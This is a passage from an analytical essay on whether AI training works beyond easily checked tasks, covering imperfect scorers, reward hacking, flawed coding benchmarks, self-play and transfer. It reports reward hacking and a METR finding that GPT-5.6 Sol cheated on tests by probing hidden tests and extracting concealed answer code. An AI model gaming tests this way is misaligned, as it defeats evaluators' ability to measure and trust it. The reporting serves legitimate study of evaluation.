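Wei's main example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score well. One problem it worked on was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. Any proposed arrangement is easy to measure, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon scores slightly better. Wei also pointed out that such a system doesn't have to generalise if the one problem it solves is valuable and nobody has solved it before. This somewhat weakens the objection about Go, since a narrow search can produce a useful discovery without any broader ability.

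Wei supported the law by noting that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones meet his first four conditions. He also noted that benchmarks without those properties struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. It is good evidence that AI tends to solve easily checked tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether trainability is proportional to verifiability.

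The qualifier "possible to solve" also matters, because some answers are easy to check but hard to find. A computer can easily check the two prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on ordinary computers. Checking a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was, so a learner has nothing to improve on. Wei's fifth condition partly covers this case. He adds that averaging over many pass-or-fail tasks gives a graded score, but that works only if the learner already passes some. MuZero had an exact score in Montezuma's Revenge and still learned nothing from it, because it never earned a point.

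Wei's list has no condition about whether the scorer can be exploited. The fourth comes closest, but a score can correlate closely with quality on ordinary attempts and stop correlating once a program searches for high scores.

### When checking is the harder job

Computer science is a major source of the belief that checking is easier than producing. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly form a class called NP, and most researchers believe that some of them cannot be solved quickly. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this doesn't show that checking is easier in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no algorithm can tell for every possible program whether it will stop. Wei himself notes that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone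 can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

A buyer can refuse work that is too obscure to check and ask for a clearer version or supporting evidence. This works well when a short piece of evidence would settle the matter. Someone who claims that a large number is the product of two primes can be made to show the primes, and a buyer can easily confirm a reported security hole by breaking in. But no short piece of evidence shows that a program has no security holes or that a drug has no rare side effects, and buyers often care about claims like these. Checking is even harder if the producer benefits from hiding a flaw, because the checker has to look everywhere to find a single hidden flaw.

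Language models show some of the same differences between tasks. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models graded solutions to several kinds of problems. They generally graded best on the kinds they were best at solving, but relative to their solving ability they did unusually well on Sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT. Both take very long to solve in the worst case but little time to check. Matrix multiplication also has a quick check, although the paper finds none and contrasts it with these puzzles. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by the same random vector exposes a wrong product at least half the time, in far fewer steps than recalculating the product the usual way. After 20 tries with new random vectors, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million. How hard a task is to check therefore depends partly on whether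 anyone has found a good method for checking it.

Wei also notes that people can make checking easier by doing some work beforehand, such as preparing an answer key or writing thorough tests. That requires someone who knows the answer, or at least what a good answer would have to do. In the IISc conversation, Hassabis was pessimistic about scientific taste, the ability to pick the right question, for which nobody can write an answer key. He called it "probably the hardest thing in science", and probably also the hardest for machines to imitate. The institute's director, Govindan Rangarajan, added that training on human feedback tends to average people's judgements, which is unlikely to produce interesting taste.

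Hassabis proposed testing for this kind of creativity by training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. That test is fairly easy to score now because physicists have spent a century confirming the theory. Nobody could have scored it in 1911, and the same would be true of a new theory that a system proposed today.

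### A scorer that is wrong 2% of the time

Suppose a program attempts a hard problem over and over, and 1% of its attempts are right. The scorer passes every right attempt but also passes 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and pass. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, 198 pass too. Only 100 of the 298 passing attempts are right, or about a third. With $p$ for the share of attempts that are right and $f$ for the share of wrong attempts that pass, the calculation is

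$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.34$$

The formula does not depend on the number of attempts. The chance that at least one attempt has passed is 95% after 100 attempts and nearly 100% after 1,000, but a passing attempt is still twice as likely to be wrong as right.

*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical account of how unreliable parts can solve problems reliably, measures the value of a checker by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a right answer is to pass than a wrong one. Here the ratio is 50, so a pass raises the odds of being right from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 2. If answers also had to pass a second check with the same error rate, 96% of those that passed both would be right, provided the second check's mistakes were independent of the first's. Running the same flawed tests again would not improve the odds.

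A given scorer is less useful on harder problems. If only one attempt in 1,000 is right, under 5% of the passing attempts are right. A scorer that is adequate for easy work can therefore be nearly useless on the hardest problems a system can solve, where it is most needed. It may still save labour. In the original example, a person who can recognise the right answer has to read about three passing attempts to find one, instead of a hundred unfiltered attempts.

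Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They had language models write short programs until one passed a standard benchmark's tests, then tested the passing programs much more thoroughly. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. Some did this so often that even unlimited attempts could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model.

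Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for wrong programs that pass. Even if computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Easy problems are solved early, so those left after many attempts tend to be hard, and a late pass is more likely to be false. When the penalty for a hidden bug was much larger than the reward for a working program, a weak model sometimes did best by making no attempt. The models are now old and the exercises were short, so the exact numbers matter less than the ceiling, which follows from simple arithmetic. The ceiling disappears when the scorer never passes a wrong answer. With a proof checker, they note, one can keep trying until a proof succeeds.

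*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, from the ability to pick out the right attempt. Coverage kept growing as models made more attempts. Where no automatic check existed, choosing the most common answer or the one a learned scorer rated highest did not keep producing better results with more attempts, because the right answer to a hard problem may turn up less than once in a hundred tries.

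### Optimizing a learned score

When nobody can write an exact check, a common substitute is a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. It is fast and inexpensive to run, but its scores only estimate what people want. Training a language model hard to raise those scores can lead to *reward hacking*, where the model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

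*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues, measured how this happens. Since asking people at every stage would have cost too much, a large reward model stood in for human judgement as the "gold" standard. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers optimized answers against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. When the method was to generate $n$ answers and keep the top-scoring one, the gain in gold score followed

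$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger language models gave better answers before optimization and gained less from it, but the gap between apparent and real improvement was about as large as for smaller models. A penalty for moving away from the usual answers did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance.

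More feedback pushes the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the average gain from any method that learns from $M$ comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in the true quality of answers, $K$ is the permitted divergence, and $q$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and moving further from the usual answers has no effect on it. Going from 10,000 relevant comparisons to 100 million raises the limit from about 4.5 standard deviations to 6.2. Knowledge limits optimization fairly directly in this case, although the knowledge is about people's preferences and not about the physical world.

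The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so comparing two answers gives no information about answers outside the data. Real reward models do generalise from one answer to another, but a formula of the same shape still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. These experiments, like Gao's, used a large reward model in place of human judges.

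### Random mistakes and blind spots

The 2% scorer in the earlier example may be much better for training than for picking an answer. Suppose each round of training makes every kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average reward. If the false passes are random, right attempts receive an average reward of 1 and wrong ones 0.02. A third of attempts are right after one round, and 96% after two. But if the false passes all come from one trick that works every time, the trick also receives a reward of 1. It starts out about twice as common as the right solution, and that ratio stays the same because both grow at the same rate. Eventually all of the program's attempts pass, but only a third are right.

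Experiments suggest that training can tolerate some errors in the scorer. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, on 374 short Python exercises and deliberately corrupted the rewards. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of attempts at an exercise. With accurate rewards, the model's score on new exercises rose from 48.7% to 89.0%. Reversing the results 20% of the time lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and 30% lowered it by about two. The uncertainty was larger than these differences, so the true loss at 20% could have been nearly three points.

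This is because reversing the results with probability $\epsilon$ multiplies the average update by $1 - 2\epsilon$. At 20%, the update is weaker but still points in the right direction. Errors in single attempts seemed to do more harm than errors affecting whole groups. The researchers drew new errors each time the model was given an exercise, so the scorer had no lasting weakness for the model to find. They say these experiments do not cover blind spots.

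*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that training can also correct for a scorer's known rates of false passes and false failures, which improved results with both artificial and real errors. But someone who knows these rates still doesn't know which wrong answers pass. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen group on coding programs, argues that a more capable model will eventually find ways to exploit any fixed reward, so the verifier has to improve along with the model. Similarly, each of KataGo's defences against the ring attack lasted only until the next adversary.

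### Failures in software

In 2026 OpenAI audited two of the main benchmarks for programming ability and found serious faults in both, even though software should be a favourable case for verification. Software tests are quick and definite, and engineers have decades of practice writing them.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems taken from real open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and it passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. The benchmark was already a cleaned-up version, for which three experts had reviewed each candidate problem. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved reliably. They found material faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one specific solution.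 For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

OpenAI had picked problems that models tended to fail, so the fault rate for the whole benchmark is lower. Still, those faults alone, which can cause correct solutions to be rejected, affect about 16% of the 500 problems. A perfect programmer who failed all the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Some models had also seen the answers and could pass by remembering them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it used the project's later release notes to guess what the hidden tests required.

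OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Reviewers judged that for 9.4% of the benchmark, the main fault was tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

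Tests that fail good work are mainly a problem for measurement. In training they waste effort, but a learner can't exploit them. Tests that check too little are more dangerous because they reward bad work. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, found a worse version of this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. On its software tasks, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

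METR (2026) reported three estimates, depending on what one does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. Even the lowest estimate depends on whether METR caught the cheating, because an undetected trick counts as a success. METR instead used slower evidence, including other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

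Software tests are still useful for training despite these failures. Models improved enormously at programming while practising on tests like these. But the scores stopped being a good measure of ability around when the models became strong, and it took teams of engineers to discover this.

### Scoring without an exact check

Outside mathematics and software, many tasks have no tests. Zhou, Liu and colleagues name chemistry, healthcare, law and business among the fields where rule-based checking doesn't naturally work. The usual workaround is to have a second language model grade the answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues note that this requires a strong grader, adds the burden of maintaining it, and is prone to reward hacking.

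Model judges can be good enough to learn from. Plesner and colleagues replaced their software tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The model trained with a judge of 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) reached a best training score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 using the real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters it reached only 0.704, still well above its starting score of 0.487. Each judge's result comes from a single run, and the judges only had to answer questions that a computer could have settled definitively, which is easier than grading legal advice. Model judges are also known to favour answers based on the order they appear in, and to change their verdicts when someone rewords the instructions.

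A *rubric* makes a judge's work more definite by dividing a vague question into specific ones. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a system that writes its own rubrics. The first covered correctness, completeness, clarity and faithfulness to the instructions, and simple calculations also checked the answer's length and penalised repetition. After 128 tasks the system added criteria, including whether the answer identifies a specific technical mechanism, constraint or historical fact. Such a list makes it easier to see why an answer scored badly. But the judge still has to decide whether the answer is correct, which was the original problem, and an answer can meet that last criterion by naming a specific mechanism that is irrelevant to the case.

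Language models can also write the checks. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that generates verifiers for computer tasks. On all four benchmarks tested, their verdicts agreed with the official ones more closely than those of seven simpler systems did. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the generated verifiers mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong ones. On another benchmark, τ²-bench, giving the system evidence and domain rules without guidance on how to write a check made the results worse, because the system invented requirements that correct solutions failed. OpenAI's engineers found the same fault in tests written by people.

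The economist Tom Cunningham expects model-based checking to spread widely anyway. In *LLM verification* (2025), he predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing whether several language models found them accurate, consistent, original and readable. Readers would probably find that useful at first. Once writers revise their work until every box is ticked, they will be optimizing against the checklist, much as training optimizes against a reward model. Agreement among the language models will then help only if they don't share the same weaknesses.

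The opposite approach is to formalize a loosely defined task so that its output can be checked exactly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes this for law. A language model would suggest a legal argument, and a formal verifier would accept or reject each step, as a proof checker does in mathematics. The article presents this as the most plausible route to legal AI with certifiable output, but it relies more on the method's success in mathematics competitions than on results in law.

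A formal verifier could probably catch a misapplied deadline or a contradiction between two clauses. It would have more trouble with words such as "reasonable", which legislators often leave open so that courts can decide each case. Someone would have to replace them with exact conditions, and the parties to a lawsuit would then look for gaps between those conditions and the intended meaning, as tax lawyers already do. KataGo's first adversary exploited the formal scoring of Go in much the same way.

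## How far language-model training has spread beyond checkable tasks

If self-play worked in Go because a computer could score games exactly and with little compute, language models should improve fastest at tasks a computer can check, and more slowly at everything else. Jason Wei's law is almost the same prediction. We can now compare it with plenty of evidence, because developers have spent about two years training language models by trial and error on a huge scale, and people use these models for tasks ranging from proofs to wedding speeches.

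Fast progress on a task without an exact check wouldn't necessarily refute the objection, because it could have several causes. Skills practised on checkable tasks might transfer to other tasks, the model might be imitating good human work it has read, or developers might have found an easily computed score for a task that seems to lack one. Transfer would weaken the objection most, since it would mean that practice under game-like conditions does prepare a system for the open world.

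### Trial and error from a well-read start

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a detailed public account of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its main experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. The model then practised on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. It made 16 attempts at each problem, giving its reasoning before its answer. A simple rule compared the answer with the known one or, for programming problems, a computer ran the program against tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

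The training method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

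R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had not trained it on worked examples of this behaviour at that stage.

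Like AlphaZero, R1-Zero learned from its own attempts and an automatic score. But AlphaZero began with random moves, while R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and some answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted online. DeepSeek had first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. R1-Zero also had no opponent to make its practice harder as it improved, and people had to supply the problems.

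The results fit the prediction fairly well. R1-Zero won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat answers. The finished model, R1, won 87.6%, although its AIME score was just two points higher than R1-Zero's. For R1, DeepSeek had added examples of good conversation and writing, and a reward model for helpfulness. It used the reward model only in the last 400 steps of training because longer use led to reward hacking. DeepSeek also reported little progress in software engineering, where tests existed but took too long to run for large-scale practice.

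### Tree search in language

R1-Zero was trained only on whether each whole attempt succeeded. Its training did not use tree search, which had given AlphaZero a better target at every move. One attempt could run to tens of thousands of tokens, and training made all of them more likely or all of them less likely, so any mistaken steps on the way to a right answer also became more likely.

The DeepSeek researchers tried tree search. They divided answers into parts, searched over the parts with guidance from a value network, and trained on the results. Language offered far too many continuations to search, and when they capped the number, the search got stuck on mediocre ones. They also struggled to train a value network that could accurately judge a half-finished answer.

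Eric Jang gave a more specific reason on the Dwarkesh Podcast why AlphaZero's search may not work well for language models. AlphaZero's selection rule depends on how often the search has tried each move, so the search has to try the same moves many times. A language model will most likely never write the same step of reasoning twice, so nearly every branch gets only one visit. Jang considered the question open and thought search might suit mathematics better than business negotiation.

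Language has a perfect simulator in a sense, because adding a word to a text has an entirely predictable result and a program can go back to any sentence and continue differently. Search still works poorly, as MuZero's did even with the true simulator when its value network was unreliable.

Grouping tokens into bigger moves may help. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds Monte Carlo tree search into training and treats 256 tokens as one move, so an attempt of 16,384 tokens has at most about 64 moves. In a comparison of moves from 128 to 1,024 tokens long, longer moves made the search less likely to find a correct solution because it had fewer places to branch. Ordinary reasoning models also do some searching in plain text, by trying an approach and going back when it fails.

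### Models that set their own problems

When people have to write the training problems, the number they can write limits how much a model can practice. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write and solve programming problems. To solve them, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that matched a set of examples. Python ran each program to find the right answer, and the system discarded programs that crashed or gave different results on two runs.

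The model received no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solved. For any other problem, the reward was one minus its success rate, so a problem it solved a quarter of the time earned 0.75. This rule partly replaces a self-play opponent by keeping the practice difficult but possible.

Two models with 7 billion parameters, trained only on coding problems they had set themselves, improved by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points across six mathematics tests. Models trained on programming problems chosen by people improved by 0.65 points in mathematics. The best model trained on mathematics problems chosen by people still scored higher in mathematics, reaching 45.8%, while the stronger of the two self-trained models averaged 39.1%. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters seemed to stop improving on the practice tasks after about 200 training steps. The "zero data" in the paper's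 title refers only to this stage of training, since the base models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text.

In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model played noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game against itself, with the rules of each game deciding who won. Its average on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A model that instead imitated 25,000 games by a stronger player reached 39.7%. AlphaZero's skill at Go did not help it play chess, so getting better at mathematics by playing these games looks like a much broader kind of learning.

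Some of the gain may have been mathematical ability the model already had. Most of the models in these two studies, including those that gained the most, belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, which responds to almost any training of this kind. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random raised its score on a standard test by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families mostly did not benefit. In the SPIRAL experiments, a Llama model from Meta gained only 2 points.

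Self-play in language is also unstable. Liu and colleagues had to compare each player's results with the usual results for that role, because one side of a game may have an advantage. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven versions of a system similar to Absolute Zero on each of two kinds of task. Removing the filter for invalid problems caused an irreversible collapse, whatever the reward. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, treats collapse as the default outcome when either the filter or the link between reward and reality fails.

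Later systems differ mainly in what does the checking. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes OPT-Zero, which practises on problems such as finding the lowest-cost plan under a set of constraints, with an existing solver program checking its work. With 8 billion parameters, it outperformed a general model with 744 billion on these problems. This result is impressive, but it is the sort of success on narrow, checkable tasks that the objection predicts.

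The objection applies less easily to J-Zero, which uses no outside check on open-ended tasks. It trains a judge alongside the model that sets problems and the model that solves them. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one is likely to be better because of how it was produced, for example by working through subtasks instead of answering in one go. The longer process serves a similar purpose to AlphaZero's tree search. *J-Zero* (2026) reports that two earlier systems peaked after two rounds, while J-Zero kept improving for all ten, by 9.5 points on checkable tests and 11.2 on uncheckable ones. Ten rounds is still a short run, and KataGo's vulnerability to the ring attack shows that a system can improve steadily by its own measure and still have a serious weakness.

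### Whether training adds abilities or draws them out

If this kind of training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, what the training can achieve depends on the text the model was first trained on. The training would be a way to get more out of human records, and it would be much less like AlphaZero than it seems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that this was the case for the methods of the time. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Trained models did better than their base models when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

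Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the base model was already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, gave it new ways of reasoning.

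A model can become much more useful even as its pass@k falls, though. If a base model solves each problem on 1% of attempts, it has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%, of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts. If the trained model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest, pass@256 drops from 92% to 70%, but anyone who needs an answer on the first try would prefer the trained model.

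The average can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it no longer solved others that the base model had sometimes solved. These losses offset more of the gains as training continued. Learning only from the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly argues that models mostly reuse abilities they already have and improve on easy problems, but that learning hard problems can expand what they can solve while making them forget some easy ones.

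Studies of what happens inside the models also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and clearly active by the end. These results are compatible if training mostly reuses existing mechanisms and adds a few new ones.

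Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "new". *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this standard is nearly impossible to meet, because a language model normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability. An untrained Go network that plays random legal moves also has some chance of beating Lee Sedol, but nobody would say that AlphaGo Zero's training merely drew this ability out. Yue and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their claim to practical numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand. With that restriction, the evidence suggests that training in 2025 mostly drew out existing abilities in fairly small models. It is much less informative about the far longer training that the largest companies have done since.

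### Where progress has been fastest

AI has improved at mathematics about as quickly as the prediction would suggest. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI system had managed before. Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems between the two scores, so the tests differ slightly, but the corrections can't account for a rise of that size.

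OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026) contains 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs that a computer can check, but the rest have no exact check. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians will have to read those one at a time.

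This is strong evidence that AI progresses quickly where answers are easy to check, but some of the speed could be because mathematics needs no observations of the world. A chemist with an equally good checker for written arguments would still have to run experiments to learn how chemicals behave.

Writing is closer to the slow end. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) observes that models optimized without a verifier tend to produce fluent but poor text, and addresses this by learning a reward that recognises expert writing. Training on the learned reward alone distorted features such as sentence length and the number of semicolons, so the researchers added simple programs that rewarded more human-like values. This brought the features back towards normal without lowering the other scores, but semicolons are easy to count because their number has so little to do with the quality of the writing.

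### Direct tests of transfer

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on checkable problems improves conversation. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same learning algorithm and the same number of prompts (5,000), changing only the type of prompt and the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from checking the response against a known answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences, which was never given a correct answer.

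| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
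| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone raised the Arena-Hard score from 26.5% to 64.2%, about 70% of the improvement from training on chat itself. On AlpacaEval, it produced about 45% of the improvement from chat training. Another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did not close the gap, scoring almost the same as the mathematics model on both chat tests.

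The transfer may be shallower than those figures suggest. The starting model had learned to continue text but had little practice in answering requests, so any training that rewarded complete answers would probably have helped a lot. Another language model judged the chat answers, and its preferences may resemble the reward model's, which would favour the chat-trained version. Yin and colleagues did check for one obvious bias by adjusting Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, and the chat-trained model still led 77.0% to 62.8%.

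Training on chat with a reward model also improved the model's mathematics and code, about as much as training on mathematics with an exact check did, except on AIME, the hardest test. So most of the improvement did not depend on exact scoring. It appeared after only about 1,000 prompts, which is hard to explain unless the model already had most of the ability. Exact checking may matter more once the easy improvements run out.

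*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also reports mixed results. In controlled experiments, training models in mathematics by trial and error preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training them to imitate worked solutions. But the reasoning models learned this way helped much less with general questions than with checkable ones. The survey suggests that studies often disagree because some base models were already better suited to the task.

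DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. R1-Zero won 53.6% of comparisons on a version of Arena-Hard without any training in conversation, while R1, which had that training, won 92.3%. Practice on checkable problems seems to make a model decent at conversation, though other kinds of training make it much better.

### Three hard cases

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, seems to directly challenge the objection. It consists of small computer games whose rules and goals the player must work out by playing. People can solve all of them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported a score of about 0.5% for the best AI system. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September using the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game.

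A system that learns unfamiliar rules from a little play does something neither AlphaZero nor MuZero did. But the games are still computer programs that respond instantly, follow fixed rules and keep an exact score, so a developer could build thousands of similar ones for practice. The result therefore weakens the claim that AI needs to know the rules or practice the particular task a lot, but not the claim about scoring. Memory also mattered a great deal. On the same day, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the model scored 99.9% on a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in its context.

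Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The systems achieved this even though persuasion has no rulebook and depends on people's minds, which Timothy B. Lee considered impossible to simulate properly.

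Imitation must explain part of this, since people have written an enormous number of speeches, sermons and advertisements. Persuasion is also easier to score than it sounds. A researcher can ask people for their opinion before and after a ten-minute conversation, or count what they donate. That is far too slow for millions of trials, but it provides enough data to train a reward model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training could make models up to 51% more persuasive. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The score measured only whether people changed their minds, so it could not show whether they had good reason to.

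Forecasting world events seems even less like Go because the answers may take months to arrive, but that delay affects only new questions. A developer can take a model whose training text ends in one year, ask it thousands of questions that events settled in the next, and score every answer at once. A common method squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so a forecast of 80% for something that happened gets a penalty of 0.04. Past events can therefore make forecasting ability easy to verify, provided the model hasn't already seen the answers. An AI system has won a seasonal forecasting cup, a contest to give the most accurate probabilities for future events, but one cup is a small sample and luck plays a large part in who comes first.

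This technique works for any task with enough known answers. *RLPR* (2025) extends it to questions whose answers are too varied for a simple rule to compare. The model reasons about a question, and the reward is the probability it then gives to a reference answer. *RLPR* needs no verifier, but someone must first write a good answer.

None of the three cases provides clear evidence of transfer. ARC-AGI-3 has an exact score, persuasion has a rough one that takes minutes, and forecasting can be scored on past events whose outcomes are already known. The cases do undermine the objection's second premise, that most open-world tasks lack at least one of the things AlphaZero had. Many more tasks have a usable score than people assumed in 2018, when the standard examples were games. Better evidence for transfer would be success at a task with few records to imitate and no quick substitute for the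 real outcome, such as running a new kind of company for ten years.

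## Experiments and data as limits on what intelligence can achieve

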